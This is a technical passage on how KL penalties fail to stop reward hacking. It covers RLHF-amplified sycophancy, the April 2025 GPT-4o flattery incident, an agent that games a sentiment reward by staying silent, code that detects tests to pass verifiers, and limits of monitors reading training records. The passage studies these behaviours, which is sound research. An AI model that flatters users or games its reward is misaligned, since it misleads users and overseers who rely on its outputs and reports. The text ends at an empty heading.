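Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how training against a learned reward can increase it. For the tilted policy, their result says that the odds of agreement are multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}]}.$$

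When β is large, training changes the rate of agreement with a false claim by about p(1 − p)/β times the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses, where p is the reference policy's rate of agreement. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.21 if the reference policy agrees 30% of the time, but only 0.001 if it agrees one time in a thousand. The same bias in the reward therefore has about 210 times as much effect in the first case.

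Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models score agreement with the user above factual accuracy. They used factual questions accompanied by a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that were factually correct, then scored all 128 with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three models, so the larger ones were not clearly better.

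They then tested whether this difference predicts what optimisation does by applying best-of-N sampling to a separate model. A larger N made the selected responses more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the other prompts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

Picking the best of a few responses produces only a small KL divergence from the reference policy, at most 1.20 nats for the best of eight by Mroueh's bound. If responses that agree with the user always scored higher than responses that correct the user, and the reference policy agreed 30% of the time, the best of eight would agree 94% of the time. The real effect is smaller wherever the scores of the two groups overlap.

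Shapira and colleagues note that they produced the two groups of responses with different instructions, so the groups may also differ in style. The reward models could be rewarding an encouraging or assertive tone instead of agreement. For a developer, this would still be a proxy error, but a different one. The best-of-N test supports the prediction more directly because it selects from samples of a model that had no such instructions.

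Many tests measure sycophancy by counting how often a model changes its answer when the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this rate depends on both how far the objection moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Post-training changes the firmness far more than it changes the effect of the objection. A change in the rate after training is therefore weak evidence that training rewarded agreement, unless the test also measures how sure the model was before the objection.

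Raising β doesn't always reduce sycophancy, either. Shapira and colleagues describe a case where agreeing responses all score 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. Suppose 1% of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0. Above β ≈ 0.445, the tilted policy agrees more often than the reference policy because agreeing responses have the higher average score. Below that weight, it agrees less often than the reference because it strongly favours the few high-scoring corrections. A weight above the threshold therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference overall than a weight below it, but makes the policy more sycophantic.

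### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

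OpenAI does not mention KL divergence, a KL penalty or a reference model in this account, so we can't tell whether a penalty was in use, how large the divergence was, or whether a higher β would have helped. The case is evidence that a company can release a sycophantic model after training on a proxy, and that the mix of rewards matters.

A made-up example shows how changing the mix of reward signals can matter even at a constant β. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.5 points for flattery and the user-feedback signal adds 1. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, flattery lowers a response's reward by 0.2 points. With equal weights, it raises the reward by 0.25 points. If the reference policy flatters 30% of the time and β is 0.2, the first mix reduces flattery to 14% and the second raises it to 60%. The divergence from the reference is 0.07 nats with the first mix and 0.19 with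 the second, so a developer watching KL would have little reason to worry.

OpenAI's checks before release also missed the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but no deployment evaluation specifically tracked sycophancy. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are among the measures OpenAI says it uses in such trials. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, those ratings share an error with the new reward signal and so aren't an independent check on it.

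### How small divergences add up

An average KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. That is enough for the trained policy to routinely give a response that the reference policy gives once in 20,000 samples. At the same average, the total is only 1 nat for a 100-token response, but 100 nats for a 10,000-token response.

The policy can concentrate its divergence in the first few tokens. For example, it can use 10 nats there to open with an unusual plan, and then continue exactly as the reference policy would after that opening. The remaining tokens add no divergence, even though all of them carry out the unusual plan. If a program averages the penalty over tokens instead of summing it, the penalty for the same opening is a tenth as large in a response ten times as long.

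Averaging over prompts similarly hides large changes. Suppose 5% of prompts contain a false belief, and training raises agreement from 30% to 100% on those prompts and changes nothing on the others. The average divergence is 0.06 nats per response, but the model no longer corrects any users with false beliefs.

The penalty also distributes the divergence unevenly over prompts. If proxy scores are normally distributed and β is the same for every prompt, the KL divergence on a prompt is proportional to the variance of its scores. Suppose one prompt in a hundred has scores with a standard deviation ten times as large as the rest. If the divergence is 0.1 nats on an ordinary prompt, it is 10 nats on one of these, but the average over all prompts is only about 0.2. A wide spread can reflect real differences in quality, but it can also come from large reward model errors on that prompt, in which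 case the policy moves furthest where the proxy is least reliable.

### Actions and the states they lead to

When a policy acts repeatedly in an environment, small changes in its actions can add up to a very different situation. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. In their example, the trained policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. The two policies' dose distributions are similar, but under the trained policy the patient's glucose typically ends up far outside the healthy range.

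In a simpler case, the reference policy leaves a safe state with probability 0.0001 at each step, and the trained policy does so with probability 0.001. The KL divergence between their actions is 0.0014 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the probability of having left the safe state is 10% for the reference policy and 63% for the trained policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on actions give no general guarantee against reward hacking. Their theorem covers any penalty that increases with the average divergence between action distributions, including KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty, they construct an environment and a correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalised objective but has a lower true reward than the reference. At each step, this policy is twice as likely as the reference to leave a good state, but both probabilities shrink as the task gets longer.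 The average divergence per step therefore goes to zero, while the share of time in the bad state does not.

That theorem depends on averaging over steps. If the environment responds to both policies in the same way, the KL divergence between complete histories equals the *sum* of the action divergences, and the divergence between the states they reach can't be larger than that sum. In the safe-state example, the sum is about 0.89 nats, a substantial change, while the average is only 0.0014 nats per step. A sum of 0.89 nats can still be enough for a harmful change, but summing prevents the same harm from looking smaller just because the task is longer. The theorem also shows only that a harmful policy *can* improve the objective, not that the best policy for that objective is harmful.

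Laidlaw and colleagues propose instead penalising differences between the policies' *occupancy measures*, the distributions of states and actions that each policy visits. The table gives the median true reward over five runs in the glucose simulator, using the best penalty weight they tried for each method.

| Training method | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward without a penalty | −599.0 |
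| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on states and actions visited | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions visited | −47.6 |
| Training on the true reward | −43.4 |

At their best weights, the action penalties prevented nearly all of the harm but did not improve on the reference policy. The occupancy penalties achieved most of the gain available from training on the true reward. The difference was much smaller in the traffic simulator, where the best action penalties also clearly improved on the reference policy. The occupancy penalties are harder to use because they require a second network to estimate the divergence during training.

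The distinction between the two kinds of KL divergence matters little for a language model that answers one prompt at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two are then the same, whether an action is the whole response or a single token. In the token version, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to it. The distinction matters once a model uses tools or holds a conversation, because files, programs and people then respond to what it does.

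### When the reference policy only predicts a trusted one

We have so far treated the reference policy as the standard of safe behaviour, but a pretrained language model predicts what people write, and it gives some probability to things those people would never do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes a KL penalty unreliable for controlling an advanced agent.

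Part of the problem is the direction of the divergence. Training the reference model to predict trusted people makes KL(trusted‖reference) small, and a KL penalty makes KL(trained‖reference) small, but neither guarantees that KL(trained‖trusted) is small. For example, suppose the trusted people never take some action, the reference policy takes it 0.5% of the time but otherwise matches them, and the trained policy copies the reference exactly. The first divergence is 0.005 nats and the second is zero, but the third is infinite.

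The main theorem concerns an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It starts by giving shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit, and then updates on what people do. Any hypothesis that has predicted people well has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, and then predicts behaviour that earns nearly the maximum reward. As long as the event has never happened, both fit the data equally well, so the variant's weight relative to the original depends only on how many extra bits it takes to describe.

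If the description takes 20 extra bits, the variants keep about a millionth of the weight. Once the event happens, an agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour with a total KL divergence of at most 20 × log(2), or about 13.9 nats. This bound doesn't grow with the number of steps that follow or depend on how safe the trusted people were. The paper's stated bound divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, so it is about twice as loose.

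More data helps very slowly. An event that is new after a year of data may need a longer description than one that is new after a day, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the simplest description of an event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

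#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B was the reference policy and also played the student. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation.

They first tried a constant KL weight per token but couldn't find one that worked. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far exceeded the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never started to learn. They therefore built a hard limit into the policy, a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

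With 20 nats of KL divergence allowed, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies received a neutral reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, when the agent established the pattern of silence. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the agent used this strategy only some of the time.

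GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and preferred the untrained model to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of them, and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer but kept the total KL budget the same, the average KL per token fell, but empty messages were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. They conclude that developers should monitor the total KL.

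With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can routinely do something that the reference policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible, though they didn't measure it, that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. The transcripts do show that an agent can lock a predictive model into a simple pattern with only a small KL divergence. They don't show that the best-scoring behaviour is usually simple, as the theorem requires. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

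#### A reference policy that asks for help

The proposed replacement is a more cautious imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by each hypothesis's plausibility. The cautious one considers only the sufficiently plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

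Suppose two hypotheses are equally plausible. Under one, the trusted person takes a dangerous action 1% of the time and a safe action otherwise, while under the other, the person always takes the safe action. Averaging the hypotheses gives the dangerous action a probability of 0.5%, so a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of 5.3 nats from the average. The cautious imitator gives the dangerous action a probability of zero, which rules it out under any finite KL budget. The imitator takes the safe action 99% of the time and asks for help 1% of the time.

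If the set of plausible hypotheses includes the correct one, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted person does. Any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is then also within that divergence of the trusted person. This guarantee doesn't prevent flaws that trusted people also have, such as flattery.

Nobody can yet compute this imitator for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues didn't test it. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. The method also needs people to be available, although in theory requests for help become rare over time. It could also limit how much better than people the agent becomes, because it keeps the agent away from radically inhuman behaviour.

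#### How far the argument reaches present models

Language models are not the idealised predictor in the theorem, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. If describing the event and the reward-seeking behaviour took one kilobyte of code, or 8,000 bits, the theorem's upper bound on the KL divergence of the switch would be about 5,500 nats. A limit of 10 nats might then prevent the switch. But the actual divergence could be far below the bound, and the silent teacher needed no more than 20 nats.

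The agent also has to find the behaviour during training, as with the isolated hacks in the heavy-tailed case. The theorem is therefore a weak reason to expect disaster from a model that answers short, familiar questions. It matters more for agents that work for a long time in changing conditions. At 0.01 nats per token, an agent could accumulate 5,500 nats of KL divergence over about 550,000 tokens, and a longer task gives it more chances to meet a situation that is new to the reference policy.

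## Why the penalty cannot tell good changes from bad, and what information can

The KL penalty depends only on the trained policy and the reference policy, not on the true reward. If people changed their minds about which high-scoring responses are good, the penalty on every policy would stay the same, and so would the tilted policy at every β. To get good changes without bad ones, a developer therefore needs information about the true reward from somewhere else.

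### One training run, two possible truths

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, turn this observation into a set of proofs. They study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the checking program, called the verifier, gives a response a reward of 1 if it accepts the response and 0 otherwise. The verifier accepts every correct response, but it also accepts some wrong ones, called hacks, such as code that passes the available tests and fails on other inputs. The proxy reward is 1 if the response is accepted and the true reward is 1 if it is correct, with both 0 otherwise, so the proxy error is 1 for a hack and 0 for any other response.

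The proofs start with one account of which accepted responses are correct and which are hacks. A second account swaps these two groups and still counts the rejected responses as wrong. The verifier's decisions fit both accounts, because under either one it accepts every correct response.

Suppose we run training twice with the same starting policy and the same random numbers, once in a world where the first account is true and once in a world where the second is. Both runs sample the same first response, receive the same reward for it and make the same update. Their second responses therefore match too, and so on until the end of training. The two runs produce identical records, including every probability, gradient and KL value.

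The same reasoning limits what a monitor can detect if it reads only the training record. Such a monitor raises the alarm equally often whether every accepted response is correct or some are hacks, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help identify them. For any accepted response, the monitor gives the same verdict under the original and the swapped account, and that verdict is wrong under one of them. So for every monitor and accepted response, the monitor is wrong at least half the time under some possible truth.

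A developer might settle for making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely, even if nobody knows exactly which are which. Moya and colleagues call this *selective control* and prove that no correction based only on the training record can guarantee it. An update that lowers the probability of hacks under one account lowers the probability of correct responses under the other. The KL penalty uses only that record, so no β guarantees selective control.

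The argument also applies to a learned reward, except that the reward model already contains some information about the true reward. The model was trained on human comparisons, so a different true reward would usually have produced a different model. But once the reward model is fixed, training against it adds no further information about the true reward unless someone collects new labels.

### What staying close to the reference guarantees

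The penalty does guarantee something. Suppose training starts at the reference policy and follows the exact gradient of the penalised objective, so the objective never falls. The acceptance rate can't exceed 1, so the KL divergence is at most (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the reference policy's acceptance rate. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits how far the probability of any fixed set of responses can move. For hacks it gives

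$$\big|P_\pi(\text{hack}) - P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{hack})\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}}.$$

The same limit applies to correct responses, since the inequality holds for any set of responses. Moya and colleagues stress that the penalty bounds how much the policy changes, but not in which direction.

Using this bound as a safety guarantee would eliminate almost all of the improvement over the reference policy. If the reference policy's acceptance rate is 25%, ensuring that the hack rate rises by at most 5 percentage points requires a KL divergence of at most 0.005 nats, and therefore a β of at least 150. At that weight, the tilted policy's acceptance rate is only about 0.1 points above the reference policy's.

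Pulling a policy back towards the reference can increase errors. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, one correct and one wrong, and the verifier accepts both. If the current policy favours the correct response more strongly than the reference does, any penalty that restores the reference's proportions makes the wrong response more common. Moya and colleagues prove this for a penalty on the ratio of the two probabilities, and a KL penalty has the same effect here.

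Chi-squared and Rényi penalties also depend only on the trained and reference policies, so they cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones either. The chi-squared theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues can guarantee an improvement only because it also uses the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

### Accepted errors at every KL weight

Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt are correct and accepted by the verifier, 5% are wrong but accepted, and 75% are rejected. The tilted policy multiplies the odds of both accepted groups by the same factor, e^{1/β}.

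| β | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected | Errors among accepted answers | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (the reference) | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 73.1% | 20% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 38.0% | 9.5% | 52.5% | 20% | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 75.8% | 19.0% | 5.2% | 20% | 1.12 |
| β → 0 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% | 20% | 1.39 |

A fifth of the accepted answers are errors at every β. Changing β only affects how far these errors rise from 5% towards 20% of all answers, and correct answers become more common in the same proportion.

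Swapping the labels, so that the larger accepted group is wrong and the smaller one is correct, does not change the policy at any β. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a rejected answer 0 and an accepted wrong answer −1, because an error that passes the checks can do more damage than one that fails them. As β falls to zero, the average true reward rises from 0.15 to 0.60 with the original labels but falls from −0.15 to −0.60 with the swapped ones. The best choice is therefore the smallest possible β with the original labels and an infinite β with the swapped ones, although the acceptance rates and KL values are identical in both cases.

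If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any error, calibration could remove the overstatement here, as it did in the Gaussian example. Giving each accepted answer a proxy reward of 0.8 instead of 1 would make the average proxy reward equal the average true reward at every β. But if the labels are swapped, the right value is 0.2, so choosing it requires knowing what fraction of accepted answers are correct. Even with the right value, a fifth of the accepted answers in the original case would be wrong.

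The share of errors among accepted answers stays constant for each prompt, but it can change when prompts are pooled. Consider two equally common prompts. On an easy one, the verifier accepts half of the reference policy's answers, and 2% of those are wrong. On a hard one, it accepts only 2% of the answers, and half of those are wrong. Errors make up 3.8% of all accepted answers under the reference policy. As β goes to zero, the policy gives only accepted answers on both prompts, and the pooled share rises to 26%. A developer who checked a random sample of the reference policy's accepted answers would greatly underestimate the trained policy's share of errors.

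### When training changes the mix

The table describes the exact optimum, but gradient training can change the mix of correct and wrong answers among those the verifier accepts. For a single prompt with one correct and one wrong accepted response, unpenalised gradient ascent on their log-odds parameters increases the relative probability of whichever is already more common. In the example, that would be the correct answer, but it would be the wrong one if the labels were swapped.

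In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied what happens when many prompts share one network. They trained a small transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. Each answer was one of 100 two-digit strings, so they could compute the policy's full distribution exactly at every step. For each problem, the verifier always accepted the correct product and one wrong string. They varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong string.

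Because the problems share parameters, an update on one affects the others. Updates from problems where the verifier accepts a wrong string raise that string's probability, and updates from problems where the verifier rejects it lower it. When every problem had a different accepted wrong string, hacks fell from about 12.8% of accepted answers to 2.5% on average, and accuracy reached 0.974. When all 64 problems had the same one, hacks ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy at 0.840, although results varied widely between random seeds. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, it no longer mattered whether problems had the same accepted wrong string.

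When every problem had its own wrong string, raising the KL weight β to 0.3 returned the share of hacks to the base model's level and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. About two-thirds of that loss comes from the change in the mix of accepted answers. If about 12.8% of them are wrong, accuracy can't exceed roughly 0.87 even if the policy never gives a rejected answer. The rest of the loss comes from rejected answers that the penalised policy still gives.

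The penalty can undo good changes as well as bad ones. Li and colleagues conclude that restoring the base model's mix helps only when that mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In their experiments, whether it was better depended on the learning rate as well as the verifier. When all 64 problems shared a wrong string, the share of hacks rose by about 3 percentage points at the original learning rate and by 60 at three times that rate.

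This is a very small model, and the researchers planted the wrong strings in its initial training data, so the 0.157 drop in accuracy is not an estimate for large language models. But the experiment does show that moving back towards the reference is not always the cautious choice.

### How much the argument rules out

The impossibility result concerns guarantees that would hold under *every* truth compatible with the verifier, and some of those truths are absurd, such as one that counts as wrong every correct product a multiplication checker accepts. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule out such truths, and that their argument no longer applies if that knowledge rules out the ones their proofs use.

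Training can reduce hacks even when people don't know exactly which responses are hacks. Suppose they are sure that one group of accepted responses is correct, and that one of two other groups, A and B, consists of hacks, but they don't know which. An update that moves probability from both A and B to the trusted group makes hacks less common without making correct responses less common, whichever group is bad. The developer has to build that knowledge into the training, because a KL penalty doesn't distinguish the trusted group from A and B.

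Reading the responses can also help. The training record contains their full text, and a programmer may see at once that some code recognises the test inputs instead of solving the problem. In the proofs, this doesn't count as information from the record, because it depends on the programmer's prior knowledge of what a correct solution looks like.

Prior knowledge about the reference policy can also restore a guarantee. If at most 0.1% of its accepted answers to each prompt are wrong, the same is true of the tilted policy at every β. When training doesn't reach the tilted policy, the KL divergence still limits how common hacks can become. If hacks make up 0.1% of the reference policy's answers to a prompt, the minimum-divergence formula used earlier shows that they can make up at most about 4% of the answers from a policy within 0.12 nats of it. If they make up 5% of the reference policy's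 answers, the limit is about 19%.

So a KL penalty is most useful when someone has already established that the reference policy rarely hacks. The penalty can then help preserve that behavior. For the same reason, a reference policy that often hacks is a poor anchor at any β.

### Audits of accepted responses

An *audit* checks a response's true quality without using the proxy, for example through an expert's judgement or a slower, more thorough set of tests. A single audit provides information that no amount of training against the proxy can, because it rules out every account of true quality that labels the audited response differently.

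Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training update. They estimate which change in the network's parameters would make hacks more likely, then push the parameters in the opposite direction. If they audit each accepted response with probability ρ, they weight each hack they find by 1/ρ, which makes up on average for the hacks they miss.

The basic version of this correction in effect repairs the reward. Suppose the correction has a strength of 1 and we audit a quarter of accepted responses at random. A hack earns 1 when nobody checks it and 1 − 4 = −3 when someone does, so its average reward is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = 0, which is its true reward. A correct response earns 1 either way. Random audits can therefore remove the proxy error from the average training signal, even though most responses go unchecked.

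The correction makes the signal noisier. If auditors check 1% of accepted responses, a hack usually earns 1 but earns −99 when an auditor catches it. The correction also fails if auditors make systematic mistakes or if some kinds of hack are never audited. In a simulation with a small neural network, Moya and colleagues used a fixed set of audited responses, and hacks remained common when that set covered only a small part of the hacks.

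Correct responses and hacks share parameters, so making one less likely can make the other less likely too. To counter this, their full method adds a step that removes the part of the correction that would change the overall acceptance rate. Correct responses and hacks together make up all accepted responses, so any reduction in hacks from the remaining correction comes with an equal increase in correct responses, at least for small steps. They prove that this gives selective control if the audits cover all the hacks that the policy produces and the correction outweighs the pull of the verifier's reward.

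The test of the method used Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code, but the verifier checked only the last code. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last code and at least one mistake before it, so copying the hint was a hack. Each training run used 320 sampled responses and was repeated with five random seeds.

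| Training | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier's reward only | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Full method, all accepted responses audited | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Full method, a quarter audited | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Basic correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Basic correction, a quarter audited | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took only 72 audits per run on average. The full method's extra step helped early in training, but the basic correction did about as well by the end.

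These runs didn't use a KL penalty, so they allow only a rough comparison between a penalty and audits. Before reinforcement learning, about 56% of the accepted answers were hacks. If that share was the same on every prompt, the tilted policy for the verifier's reward would answer correctly at most 44% of the time, at any β. That limit is much higher than the 2.2% accuracy from unpenalised training but less than half of what the audits achieved.

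The task favoured the method, because there was one obvious hack and the audit labels were always right. If hacks took many forms, the method would probably need more audits, since learning to avoid one hack would help less with the others.

### More comparisons

In RLHF, the usual way to get more information about the true reward is to collect more preference comparisons. Aouad and colleagues ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons, M, can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of responses suits any given prompt. For any policy that uses the comparisons and stays within K nats of a reference policy, they prove that

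$$\text{true gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from K is the familiar bound on what even a perfect reward can gain. The limit from M comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives only an average reward. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM suitable responses in the data, and the highest of m normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

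Aouad and colleagues also show how to choose comparisons and build a proxy whose true gain grows at the same rate, up to a constant factor, even when the labels are noisy. They conclude that the budget K should grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget prevents some of the possible improvement, and a larger one can't increase the maximum gain.

The limit on useful divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons, so extra data raises it slowly. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the limit is about 8.7 nats, and the true gain can't exceed 4.2 standard deviations. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the limit on divergence by only 0.69 nats and the limit on true gain by about 4%.

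The model doesn't explain why the true reward falls when training goes too far. The proxy in the proof is calibrated because it is the expected true reward given the comparisons. Averaged over possible datasets, the policy therefore gains as much true reward as proxy reward at every K. Going past the recommended budget wastes divergence but does no harm. The shortfall remains, since at 12 nats a perfect reward could gain 4.9 standard deviations, while the comparisons allow at most 4.2. Reward models in practice don't compute this expectation exactly, so they can also overstate the gain and cause net harm.

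To test how the gain depends on M, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each training prompt. For each proxy, they searched for the amount of optimisation that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts, using both best-of-n sampling and approximate tilted policies.

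A constant plus a term proportional to √log M fitted the peak gold scores well. Its R², the share of variation a curve explains, ranged from 0.947 to 0.992 across proxy sizes, label types and optimisation methods. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for growth proportional to √M and 0.571 for growth proportional to M. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

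The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well as growth proportional to √log M with noiseless labels (0.990) and slightly better with noisy ones. The two curves are hard to separate because log M only doubles over the range, from 6.4 to 12.6. With noiseless labels, however, statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the rule for setting K only indirectly.

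More comparisons slowly shrink the errors caused by too little data, but they don't correct a bias that the labellers share. Matching K to log M changes only how far the policy exploits the remaining error.

### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same task, for example from different random starting points. Policy training can use their average score or a more cautious combination, such as their lowest score.

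Averaging reward models reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. Suppose the noise variance of 0.25 in the Gaussian example consists of 0.15 shared by all the models and 0.10 independent for each. Averaging five models then reduces the noise variance to 0.17, and the overstatement at 2 nats falls from 0.45 to 0.31. However many models are averaged, the overstatement stays above about 0.28.

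Using the lowest score from several reward models reduces the scores of responses on which the models disagree, so training exploits uncertain scores less. But disagreement is an imperfect sign of error, so this method also penalises good responses that happen to be unusual and gives no protection against a hack that every model overrates.

An ensemble whose models all learn from the same comparisons adds no new information about the true reward. Unlike a single model's score, it can show where the comparisons leave a score uncertain. But if two possible true rewards would have produced the same comparisons, they would also have produced the same ensemble, so the swap argument still applies to them. This fits the experimental finding by Eisenstein and colleagues, which both Moya and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

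### Repairing the reward

People can also use feedback to correct the proxy itself. In the example with accepted errors, a stricter verifier that rejected all the hacks would leave no gap at any β. If it caught only half of them, 2.5% of the reference policy's answers would still be accepted but wrong. Training would still amplify these remaining hacks, raising their share to 11% as β goes to zero, compared with 20% without the repair.

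The number of errors a repair removes is a poor guide to its value. Li and colleagues set up a verifier that accepted two wrong strings on each of the 64 problems, one shared by all the problems and one specific to each. They compared a repair that made the verifier reject the shared string with one that made it reject all the specific strings. Each repair removed 64 accepted errors.

After training from the same starting model, the policy reached an accuracy of 0.987 with the common string removed and 0.909 with the specific ones removed. Tripling the learning rate widened the gap from 8 to 38 percentage points. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so a developer watching it would not have seen the difference.

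Li and colleagues therefore recommend auditing for wrong answers that the model already tends to produce on many prompts, instead of just counting the verifier's mistakes. They haven't tested this on a large language model. A common error there would more likely be a habit than one identical string, for example writing code that detects the tests. A repaired verifier would have to reject every form of the habit, because training would continue to reward any form it accepted.

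## Experiments that vary the KL weight

If a KL penalty discourages good and bad changes alike, then changing β in a real training run should mainly change how far the policy moves. Experimental results mostly fit this prediction, though they can appear to contradict each other. In one set of runs, the penalty did nothing that stopping early wouldn't have done. In another, the right weight turned a large loss of true reward into a small gain. In a set of runs from 2026, policies hacked a learned judge about equally badly at every weight from 0 to 0.1.

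### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues ran most of their gold-judge experiments with no KL penalty at all. They started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations and optimised them with PPO. Since the KL divergence kept growing, a single run showed the gold score at many distances from the reference policy. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

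where a and b are constants fitted for each proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β has nothing to do with the KL weight.) For best-of-n sampling, the curve was d(a − bd) instead.

The first formula peaks at d = e^{a/b − 1}. At x times that distance, the gain is x(1 − log x) times the peak gain, whatever a and b are. A run that stops at half the best KL therefore keeps 95% of the peak gain, and one that stops at twice the best KL keeps 92%. At about 7.4 times the best KL the gain is gone, and at ten times the policy is worse than when it started, by about half the peak gain.

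Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to their data rather than deriving it, and they don't expect it to hold near the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. They tested the best-of-n formula more strictly, choosing it after seeing scores up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then finding that it predicted the scores up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

In the PPO runs, b fell smoothly as the proxies got larger, while a barely changed. The peak therefore moved further out and got higher, but it didn't go away. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance.

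A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less from training. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak and to go past it. A KL budget that suits one method is therefore a poor guide for the other. The methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL.

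### The penalty as early stopping

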